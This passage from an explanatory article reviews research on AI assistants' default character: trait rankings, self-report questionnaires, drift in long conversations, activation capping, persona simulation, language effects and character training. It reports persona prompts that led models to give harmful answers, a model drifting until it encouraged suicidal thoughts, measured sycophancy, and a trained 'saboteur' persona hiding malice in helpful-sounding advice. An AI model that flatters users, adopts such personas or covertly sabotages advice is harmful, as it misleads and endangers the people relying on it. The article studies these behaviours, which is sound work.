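| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

*Conservative* also rose 61 places, while *idealistic* fell 62, *nostalgic* 52 and *enthusiastic* 47. A developer can evidently move a trait most of the way down the table without changing the base model, so shared pretraining text can't determine where *poetic*, or even *patient*, ranks for an assistant. But *structured* was already near the top in GPT-4o, and the comparison doesn't show whether a developer could move it as far.

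The direction of the change fits the idea that OpenAI wanted a more professional assistant. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that GPT-5's personality was colder and more mechanical, so at least some of them preferred the more expressive character. If the job does lead to one kind of assistant, it seems to do so through what developers want from the product as well as what users like.

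The rank correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is 0.831, with a typical difference of 24 places. This difference is smaller than the average between companies but larger than the one between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are only one pair of models from one company.

### How assistants describe themselves

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires, and assistants readily fill them in. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by Körner, Osterholz and Egloff that compared 70 people with seven models, most of them older ones such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

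Such a profile sounds like the default Assistant, but it's unclear what a human questionnaire measures in a language model. People who agree with one statement about anxiety usually agree with others, which justifies adding their answers up into a score. Models' answers may follow other patterns, so Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, looked for the patterns that occur among models and built a questionnaire around them.

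Their starting point was an earlier study in which some of the same researchers had given 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires with 1,411 statements in total. One dimension explained 47.1 percent of the variance between models. It reflected how far a model presented itself as a being with experiences, and the researchers named it the Pinocchio Axis. When they reanalysed the answers, this axis split into two components:

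- Component A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions. Two typical statements are "my emotions get out of control" and "gaining power is one of my ambitions".
- Component B covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. A typical statement is "even little things can make me happy".

Plisiecki and colleagues wrote 24 statements for each component, in three versions: the original wording, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same facet. They gave them to the 41 models from the earlier study that were still available, each statement in a fresh conversation. Scores on the same component correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with only 0.27 for different components. Because the versions had no text in common, a model's score can't just reflect its reaction to particular sentences.

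The two components appeared in all three versions, though less clearly in the one with new statements, where only 54 percent of the statements for B matched the component they were meant to measure. The researchers also split the 41 models at random into groups of 21 and 20, a hundred times. Each time, they used one group to choose the best wording of every statement and tested the resulting questionnaire on the other, where it worked about as well. This tested the selection of statements, but not whether the same components would emerge from each group separately. Better evidence for the components comes from a second sample of 206 open-weight models, of which 183 gave enough valid answers. Two components fitted those answers better than one, although the fit was only borderline by the usual standards.

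The models differ widely in the distress they report. The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement) and sorted the 41 models by their scores on A. On statements about distress, the lowest quarter averaged 0.19 and the highest quarter averaged 0.54. These averages correspond to about 2 and a little over 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint. Sorting by A guarantees some gap, because the distress statements are part of A, but not one this large.

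Most of the gap closed when the researchers asked the same models to answer as a typical person would. The lowest quarter rose from 0.19 to 0.47, while the highest quarter rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. All of these models can evidently answer as an anxious person would, and they differ mainly in whether they will give such answers as themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues call this "gating" and attribute it to training that discourages assistants from claiming certain experiences. They stress that the scores are no evidence either way about whether a model suffers.

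### What post-training does to self-reports

The second sample included 67 models that the researchers could test both before and after post-training. The post-trained version scored higher on B in 62 of the 67. Scores on B rose by an average of 0.20, and the average change was positive for all 11 organisations in the sample. Scores on A rose by an average of only 0.04, but individual changes ranged from a decrease of 0.39 to an increase of 0.41.

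Assistants from different developers thus describe themselves as similarly warm but differ in how much distress they report. Consecutive models from a single developer can also differ. Post-training lowered the score on A from 0.47 to 0.08 in one version of Qwen 3.5, but raised it in a similar-sized model from the previous generation. Across the whole sample, model series explained only about 16 to 22 percent of the variance in scores.

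Larger post-trained models report less distress than smaller ones (size and A correlate at −0.42), but size has almost no relation to A among base models (0.11). Plisiecki and colleagues suggest this may be because companies set stricter limits on their most capable models. They hadn't planned to test for this pattern and want to see it confirmed on new models. The pattern also holds within single generations of a series, so the tendency of large models to be newer doesn't fully explain it.

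The rise in B is some evidence against the simplest text explanation, under which a base model would already describe itself as the warm Assistant does. But the increase of 0.20 includes the effect of a difference in answer format. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to answer with a number from the scale, while the post-trained models answered freely in a chat.

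If the increase does come from post-training, both the job explanation and the copying explanation can account for it. Plisiecki and colleagues, whose account also draws on text, propose that human society supplies a general picture of a warm, helpful and unthreatening assistant, which developers turn into example answers, preference data and safety rules. In the OLMo models, the largest changes in A came during SFT, which suggests that the example answers matter most for A.

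### Shared manners and uneven restraint

In several of these studies, assistants are more alike in the traits they show than in those they avoid. Krishna and colleagues found that the nine assistants' trait rankings differed less at the top than at the bottom. They connect this with earlier research suggesting that training amplifies behaviour better than it suppresses it. Plisiecki and colleagues found that post-training raised warmth almost everywhere but had no consistent effect on reports of distress.

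*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast among 18 models. A language model acting as judge used an adapted version of the Myers-Briggs personality-type test to describe how each model communicates. The models clustered around one default persona, which the paper attributes to common incentives in training, but their sycophancy varied widely.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour that might help or harm users. It used 48,540 simulated conversations about everyday problems, six per behaviour for each model. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart in how often they showed desirable behaviour, but 38.6 points apart in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour.

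The ten models also shared a weakness in supporting users' own learning, their lowest-scoring area, where they avoided undesirable behaviours only 16.3 percent of the time. An assistant that has learned to get tasks done might well have this fault, whichever company made it.

The four studies measure different things, so their agreement is suggestive at best. One plausible reason for the pattern is that nearly every developer wants a helpful and courteous assistant, while the prohibitions depend on company policy and how much effort goes into enforcing it. In that case, the similarity in manner is weak evidence of where the character came from, and we can learn more about individual training recipes from the differences in restraint.

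All nine assistants that Krishna and colleagues tested ranked sycophancy near the bottom of the traits. But the trials offered "sycophantic" by name, as one of two options, so they tested which traits an assistant accepts as a description of how to behave. An assistant can reject that label and still flatter people. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes figures from Anthropic on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

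### How judges and wording affect the comparison

A judge model can make assistants look more alike than they are. Suppose one assistant chooses playful over structured in 60 percent of trials and another in 20 percent. If the judge misclassifies half of the playful answers as structured, perhaps because they contain bullet points, it will record 30 percent and 10 percent, halving the difference between the assistants. Random mistakes can instead lower the rank correlations between assistants, because they scramble each assistant's table separately. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have been biased even though it was a base model.

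Comparing a judge with people helps to show how serious the problem is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review a selection of cases, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

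The chance-corrected agreement was 0.667, which implies that the judge and the experts would agree by chance in about half of the cases. The judge does much better than chance, but it still disagrees with the experts in one case out of six. These disagreements matter more for small differences between models than for a spread of 38.6 points.

The list of traits can also make assistants look more alike than they are. Structured, systematic, precise, methodical and analytical are separate entries in the list of 144, so a single preference for orderly writing counts five times in the correlation between two assistants. Other traits are plainly good or bad, and people asked to choose would presumably also avoid foolish and sycophantic. Without a comparison with people, it's hard to say how much of the agreement is specific to AI assistants.

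A related problem is that assistants from every company answer strangers courteously, so a judge who reads one answer at a time may see mostly that courtesy. Krishna and colleagues tested only single exchanges, which leave little room for stubbornness or sentimentality to show, and they note that a model's personality may change as a conversation goes on.

Questionnaires don't need a judge, but their results depend on the wording. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave their new questionnaire to the 41 models, one set of instructions asked about the model's own functional counterpart of each state, so that a statement about joy would concern whatever in the model plays the role of joy. The models ranked differently under these instructions than under plain instructions to answer as themselves, and the two rankings correlated at 0.60 for component A and 0.43 for B. After the researchers rephrased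 the statements themselves in functional terms, with openings such as "I process", those for B no longer measured that component.

Some models also tend to agree with a statement whatever it claims. Plisiecki and colleagues detected this with pairs of opposite statements, since a model that agrees with both is probably not responding to their content. In the larger sample, scores on A and B had a correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.03 once the researchers corrected for this tendency. Without the correction, the tendency to agree would have looked like evidence that these models share a rich and troubled inner life.

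Even a reliable questionnaire may not predict behaviour. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively when carrying out a task. Plisiecki and colleagues make no claim about behaviour for this reason. They cite another questionnaire designed for language models, which gave highly reliable scores that largely failed to predict the models' open-ended answers.

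### Relative scores

An Elo rating measures how consistently an assistant picks one trait over another, not how strongly it expresses the trait. If an assistant always picks "structured" over "methodical" because of a trivial preference for the word, the two traits would end up far apart in its ratings, though its answers might read the same either way. An assistant with the opposite preference would have very different ratings for these two traits, and a user would never notice.

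Relative scores can hide differences as well. Suppose one assistant is extremely structured, very warm and fairly playful, and another is mildly structured, barely warm and not playful at all. Their traits rank in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. An Elo table also has a fixed average, so no assistant can have high ratings on everything. If developers made every assistant twice as expressive on all 144 traits, the tables might not change.

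AA-PersonalityBench, a benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, avoids these problems by scoring each trait separately. It covers how models communicate, not whether their answers are correct. A judge assesses 30 personality traits, which Artificial Analysis combines into eight indexes. Artificial Analysis also measures 21 other characteristics. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour a particular communication style.

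A gap between two models on one of these indexes is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, which the short description on the evaluations page doesn't give. Suppose a judge rates three models' warmth at 71, 73 and 75 out of 100. All three are quite warm, and readers might struggle to tell them apart. If the benchmark then rescales the results so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 100, the scores become 0, 50 and 100, and the first model seems to have no warmth at all. Adding a fourth model rated 35 would raise the first model's score from 0 to 90, even though its answers hadn't changed. A fixed scale with a written description of each level would avoid this problem, as would a simple count, such as the number of words in an answer.

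## How firmly one model keeps its default character

Questionnaires and contests between pairs of traits measure an assistant at only one moment. They can show that assistants from different companies start out much alike, but not how long an assistant keeps that starting character as a conversation continues.

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it up the side, while a marble on a flat table stays where the push left it. If the Assistant were an attractor in this strict sense, a model that had slipped into another character would find its way back without help. Let p be a model's position on the Assistant Axis in its reply number t, let p* be its default position, and let u be the effect of the user's latest message:

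p(t) = p(t−1) + k · (p* − p(t−1)) + u(t)

The strength of the pull toward the default is k. Suppose the default is at 10 and a conversation has moved the model to 2. If k is 0.5 and the next messages have no effect of their own, the following replies are at 6, 8 and 9. If k is 0, they all stay at 2.

A model might also have no memory of its position, so that each reply depends only on the message it answers. Such a model would be hard to tell apart from one that does have this memory, because it would seem to return to the Assistant whenever the user asked about a spreadsheet and to have left it permanently if the user kept talking about a bereavement.

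### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations with Gemma, Qwen and Llama in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs, so that the result wouldn't depend on the habits of one simulated user. For each domain, the researchers wrote five users with short backstories and Kimi K2 supplied twenty topics per user, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Gemma, Qwen and Llama had no system prompt. A person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

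In the coding and writing conversations, the average position on the axis fell slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it ended much closer to the role-playing end. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, although nobody had asked the model to play a role or tried to make it break its rules.

The lowest positions tended to come just after messages that asked for writing in a particular voice, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings (one complained that it was "still hedging"), demanded to know what some experience was like, or disclosed something painful, such as hands that shook badly in a pottery class. Practical and technical requests kept the position high.

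The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the next reply, as mentioned earlier. It predicted only 10 percent of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The two figures look odd together, but a model with no memory of its position could produce both. Suppose the latest message fully determines the position. The change between two replies then depends equally on the latest message and the one before it. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of r, the share of the variance in the change that the latest message explains is

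(1 − r) / 2

This is 50 percent for unrelated messages and 10 percent for r = 0.8. People stay on a subject, so a seventh message about grief usually follows a sixth. One can tell from the seventh message alone that the reply will be far from the Assistant, but not whether the previous reply was just as far away.

So the regression fits a model that responds to its context, and it gives no sign of a pull back to the default. It can't rule out a weak pull, because a pull would make the change in position depend on the previous position, which the regression left out. The therapy-like conversations ended low, but that doesn't rule out a pull either. In the formula above, if k is 0.5 and each message pushes the model by −3, the position settles at 4 even though the pull continues.

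If the regression holds late in an emotional conversation, a practical question there should bring the model most of the way back to the Assistant. This prediction extrapolates from messages that mostly came from different conversations. Lu and colleagues also note that the latest message depends on what came before, so it is partly a proxy for the whole history. One could test the return directly by asking the same practical question after fourteen turns of debugging and after fourteen turns about grief. Even a full return would be weak evidence of an attractor, because a practical question itself pushes the model toward the Assistant.

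The conversation's history also seems to affect how firmly a model keeps its default character. For example, the Qwen persona that claimed to be conscious in *Where is the Mind?* persisted through plain questions about who it was until the researchers edited the model's stored results. *ContextEcho* found that many frontier models lose some of their assistant manner in long coding sessions, although coding was among the steadiest domains in Lu and colleagues' much shorter conversations.

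A single instruction can also move a model away from its default character. Lu and colleagues gave the three models prompts that told them to play someone who would willingly answer a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the questions without the persona.

In another test, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges by pairing 275 roles with ten harmless questions, then followed each exchange with harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the next answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. However, the role presumably stayed in the system prompt during the second exchange, so the model was still being prompted to play it rather than return to the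 Assistant character.

Since the models didn't reliably hold their position, Lu and colleagues built something that holds it for them. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the activation's position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 along the axis to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They put the floor near the position of a typical default reply and applied it at eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted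 so far from its default character that it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region of persona space. Even this may slightly overstate the finding, because "tethers" implies that something pulls a model back when it drifts too far, and their measurements don't isolate such a pull.

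### A thousand assigned personas

The pull toward the default might also show when a model plays a large cast of characters. If the model keeps slipping back toward its default, those characters should resemble one another.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much personas differ when the same model plays them all. The researchers drew random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and medical history, and discarded the incomplete and contradictory ones, which left 1,144 personas. Each of eight models played every persona. In each role, the model filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced itself three times. For comparison, the researchers used questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

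Each persona's 44 answers can be treated as a point in a 44-dimensional space, as can each person's. Coverage measures how much of the region occupied by people the personas also reach. Xiao and colleagues drew a sphere around each person, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one persona, so a coverage of 0.64 means that 36 percent of the people had no simulated persona inside their sphere.

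A cast can reach most of the human cloud and still bunch up in a few places, so they measured clustering separately, with the Hopkins statistic. It compares two kinds of distance. One runs from a randomly chosen place to the nearest persona, the other from a persona to its nearest fellow persona:

H = (sum of distances from random places) / (sum of distances from random places + sum of distances from personas)

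If four personas lie on a line at 1, 1.1, 9 and 9.1, then three random places at 3, 5 and 7 are 1.9, 3.9 and 2 from the nearest persona, a total of 7.8. Three of the personas are each 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, a total of 0.3. H is the first total divided by the sum of both, 7.8/8.1, or 0.96. If the personas are evenly spaced at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the totals are 3 and 6, and H is 0.33. Personas scattered at random give an H of about 0.5.

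The last column of the table estimates the number of independent directions in which answers vary around a typical persona.

| Who answered | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Local dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| HER-32B (role-play model) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play model) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
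| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play model) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Seven of the eight models clustered more than people did. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, spread its personas out evenly, but mostly in places where there were no people. It also followed its instructions poorly. When it introduced the same persona three times, the three texts differed in style almost as much as introductions of different personas. As Xiao and colleagues went from 50 to 1,100 personas, the other models' coverage grew slowly and their clustering got worse.

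The clusters may reflect the Assistant's default character. Xiao and colleagues consider post-training a plausible but unproven cause, and some of their examples resemble a cautious assistant's answers. On one socially sensitive question, Qwen 3 32B gave the neutral answer for two very different personas, and its most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered around the same middle rating.

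But other results don't fit a pull toward the default. The profiles assign each persona a low, neutral or high level of every personality trait, and such a pull should shrink the gap between high and low, but in most models the gap was enormous. Cohen's d measures a gap by dividing the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. Differences between groups of people are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and psychologists call 2 huge. In Qwen 3 32B, the average gap was 13.7, and the sociable and unsociable personas were caricatures that didn't overlap.

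The assigned levels also complicate the comparison with people, who were not assigned any. Three levels on each of five traits allow only 243 combinations, so many of the 1,144 personas must share a profile. A model that followed the profiles faithfully would cluster its personas for that reason alone, so some of the extra clustering may come from the prompts.

The role-play models are also hard to reconcile with the Assistant explanation. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama 3.1 8B after further training on literary characters, which should weaken the default character's influence. After this training, however, its clustering on the questionnaire rose from 0.69 to 0.91, and it gave the middle answer 83.7 percent of the time. Yet its answers on the moral scenarios were the most varied of all eight models. If one character were behind every persona, answers would presumably be more uniform on both tasks.

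The models seem to keep part of a profile and drop the rest. Averaged over the eight models, the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender 89 percent of the time and its country 86 percent, but its age only 30 percent and its social class 23 percent. As a result, a retired Portuguese docker and a young Portuguese lawyer come out as much the same man. This lack of variety may have nothing to do with the Assistant. Finding out would require measuring how far each persona's answers lie from the model's own default answers, and running the same test on base models. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow a persona instruction.

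### Which texts a persona claims as its own

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* looks for traces of the Assistant in a model playing another persona. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries, both as each persona and with no persona, and judged whether it had written them.

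When given a persona, the model claimed that persona's summaries as its own with an average probability of 0.78. The probability was lower under every other persona. With no persona, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. A pirate prompt evidently changes both the model's vocabulary and which texts it claims as its own.

The claims weren't symmetrical. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. To explain this, the paper uses the model's average uncertainty about the next token, H, as it reads a text under a given prompt. One might expect a persona to disown a text that its real writer would have found much easier to predict. That rule worked for personas close to the Assistant, such as the professor, and failed for the pirate and the dragon. For those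 distinctive personas, a comparison with the Assistant did better:

advantage = H(text, read as the Assistant) − H(text, read as the persona)

Suppose a model's uncertainty about a summary with many mentions of doubloons is 3.1 when it reads the summary as the Assistant and 2.4 when it reads it as a pirate. The pirate's advantage is 0.7, so the model playing the pirate says it wrote the summary. For a dry agency summary, the uncertainty is 1.8 as the Assistant and 2.0 as the pirate. The advantage is −0.2, so the model playing the pirate says it didn't write the summary, regardless of who wrote it.

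To check whether any ordinary character could serve as the reference point, the paper tried each of the 22 personas in the Assistant's place. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive personas, but between 15th and 22nd for the personas most like it.

The paper speculates that the model weighs whether the current persona or the Assistant wrote a text. The Assistant would then remain available inside a model that is playing a pirate. But the uncertainty under the Assistant prompt comes from a separate run, so the correlation doesn't show that the model computes that uncertainty while playing the pirate. The rule also predicts only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual claims for a persona left out of the fitting.

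If the speculation is right, the Assistant is a reference point, which is weaker than an attractor. The pirate's texts are measured against the Assistant's expectations, but the model stays in the pirate role. A smaller experiment in the same paper also points away from a pull toward the Assistant. Llama answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and then read the answers under an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt. By token 80, about sixty words in, the gap had narrowed considerably because the model's predictions had shifted toward the character in the text, even though the instruction still called for the Assistant.

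### The same model in another language

Translation is about the mildest possible disturbance, because the questions and instructions keep their meaning. If the default character were firmly fixed, translating them should not change it.

Yoo and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B differed between languages. They checked this result with a second method, which derives a persona vector for the Assistant by contrasting the default character with only five roles from the far end of the axis.

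| Languages, by share of web pages | Persona vector, average cosine with English | Assistant Axis, average cosine with English |
|---|---|---|
| High (11 languages, such as Spanish) | 0.918 | 0.846 |
| Medium (10, such as Arabic) | 0.860 | 0.777 |
| Low (9, such as Swahili) | 0.713 | 0.577 |

The persona vectors' cosines correspond to angles of about 23 degrees for the first group and 45 degrees for the last. The ordering is the same under both methods, so it doesn't depend on which roles stand in for "not the Assistant". Yoo and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary overlap with English explained the trend in the axis, and it didn't. Tokenization explained some of the trend, since models split rare languages into more and smaller pieces, but a language's share of the web still mattered after they allowed for that.

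Much of Qwen's default character survives a change of language, and its role seems to be the same in nearly every one. The evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction inclines a model to say. In 30 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the axis was "recommendations", "policies", "activities", "actions" or "subsidies".

The default's position is less constant across languages. Yoo and colleagues compared the default in each language with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for activation capping in Qwen. Only the English default lay above that floor. In the other thirty languages, capping would change the model's ordinary replies even when nobody had asked it to play a role, and the effect would be largest in the rarest languages.

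The Assistant may be less stable in a low-resource language such as Swahili, with less distance to cover before the model takes on another character. Some evidence comes from the harmful answers Qwen gave when told to play an amoral chatbot. These lay closer to the default in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones (0.057 against 0.080, as a fraction of the typical activation length), but the comparison covers only three low-resource and two high-resource languages, and the margins of error overlap.

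Qwen stayed fully in character in 82 percent of role-playing answers in high-resource languages, but in only 38 percent in low-resource ones. The axis is also shorter in low-resource languages, which means that the default and the roles are closer together. All of Qwen's characters, including the Assistant, may be less distinct in languages such as Swahili. In that case, the default would be less clearly defined in those languages rather than easier to leave.

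Judging by their answers, closed assistants also change character with the language. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* that gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each answered it thirty times in English and thirty times in Chinese, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also answered in French. Several of the assistants rated themselves differently depending on the language.

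A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Averaging thirty runs shrinks this noise by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so a consistent difference between languages is unlikely to be chance. The difference could still come from the translation, if a statement sounds more boastful in Chinese than in English. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour.

*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave answers more concerned with relationships and context when prompted in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical answers when prompted in English.

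Anthropic studied real conversations with Claude and reduced the thousands of values expressed in its replies to a few scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. According to The Decoder, the analysis covered more than 300,000 conversations and found systematic differences between languages and between Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned assumptions and warned of risks unprompted. Tran (2026) reports in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* that Claude was warmer and phrased its replies more politely in Arabic.

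These differences may be modest. The four scales captured only about 15 percent of the variation left after Anthropic had allowed for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also assigned the value labels, and Anthropic checked them for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out. Good manners may also require warmth in Arabic. A person who is brisk in one language and courteous in another hasn't necessarily changed character, and the same seems true of a chatbot.

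### A steady character and a shared one

Conversations, assigned personas and translation all shift a model's default character, and none of the experiments isolates a force that brings it back. The Assistant looks more like a character the model starts with and resumes when a request suits it than one the model is pulled back to. Its role as a reference point for other personas is the strongest candidate for something more persistent, but that evidence comes from one model.

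How firmly each model keeps its character doesn't determine whether different models share one. On a scale that makes their positions comparable, three models might all be at 9 on the Assistant Axis when they write code and at 3 when they talk about grief. Each would be unstable, even though their positions always matched. Three other models might stay at 9, 5 and 1 whatever the subject, which would make them perfectly steady but quite different from one another.

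Gemma, Qwen and Llama are closer to the first case, at least in the direction they moved. All three kept their default character in coding and writing conversations and drifted from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. So the models may also be alike in which situations move them away from the default. Researchers comparing assistants should therefore keep the language and kind of conversation the same, or they may mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in character.

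The job explanation uses "attractor" in yet another sense, to mean that training leads to the same character from different starting points. This could be true even if the finished model drifts from that character within ten turns. Similarly, evolution can lead many lineages of animals to the same body shape even if no individual animal can regrow a leg. A push during a conversation changes the model's context but not its weights, so researchers have to change the training to test the claim about training.

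## Changing the training recipe or the base model

Google's and Meta's assistants differ in both their base models and their post-training, so comparing the finished products can't show which of the two shaped the default character. Researchers can separate these influences by applying one post-training recipe to several base models, and several recipes to one base model. The smallest experiment that does both produces four assistants:

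| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | A1 | A2 |
| Base model B | B1 | B2 |

Suppose a judge rates their warmth at 7 for A1, 3 for A2, 8 for B1 and 4 for B2. The effect of the recipe is the average difference within a row, and the effect of the base model is the average difference within a column:

recipe effect = ((A1 − A2) + (B1 − B2)) / 2 = 4

base effect = ((B1 − A1) + (B2 − A2)) / 2 = 1

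Here the recipe matters four times as much as the base model. If B2 had scored 8, the recipe would have mattered a lot for base model A and not at all for base model B, and the averages would not have shown this difference.

Each explanation of the shared character makes its own predictions for the four assistants:

| Explanation | A1 and B1 (same recipe) | A1 and A2 (same base model) |
|---|---|---|
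| Job | Alike | Alike, if both recipes select for good assistance |
| Text | Alike, if the base models learned from similar text | Mostly alike |
| Copying | Alike | Different, unless both recipes borrow from the same assistant |

The conditions in the table often hold. Different companies train their base models on much the same web pages, and several popular open training recipes use answers written by ChatGPT. All four assistants could therefore match under any of the explanations, so a mismatch is more informative than a match.

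### One recipe for three model families

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used one recipe to train eleven characters into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters included sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, a remorseful one that keeps apologising, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They started from finished assistants rather than base models, so the recipe had to replace the character each model already had from its developer.

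For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution, which here means about ten statements in the first person about how the assistant behaves. Training then had two stages:

1. In distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treated the larger model's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected.
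2. In introspection, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides in character. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts.

The training mostly changed the models' manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. The sarcastic version also refused, but joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. The poetic version brought up rivers that carve stone by patience.

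Maiya and colleagues measured the change with a contest between traits that they devised and that Krishna and colleagues later used on frontier assistants. Before the training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44, so a trait's ranks in two models typically differed by about 46 places. Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal, Llama towards colloquial, and Gemma towards excitable and even anxious. After all three were trained on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87 and the typical difference was about 22 places. The shared recipe had made the three models more alike than the average pair of frontier assistants, whose rankings correlate at 0.763.

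Some of this increase may come from more consistent choices. The ratings were bunched around the neutral score before training and spread out widely afterwards, so chance probably affected the earlier rankings more. If two rankings are equally reliable, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two runs of the test on the same model. Suppose it was 0.6 before training and 0.95 after. The true correlations would then be 0.73 and 0.92, so the models would still have converged, but far less dramatically.

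Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the characters persisted when the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. To measure this, they trained a classifier to recognise the eleven characters from a single answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Steering preserved the character better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained characters persisted best on average.

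In a harder test, the original assistant wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognising the intended character in the continuation. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with margins of error of about 3 points.

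| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, distillation only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than a prompted character | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| MMLU, original assistant | 67.4% | 74.1% | 60.6% |
| MMLU, loving character | 65.3% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| MMLU, saboteur | 53.9% | 73.5% | 56.8% |

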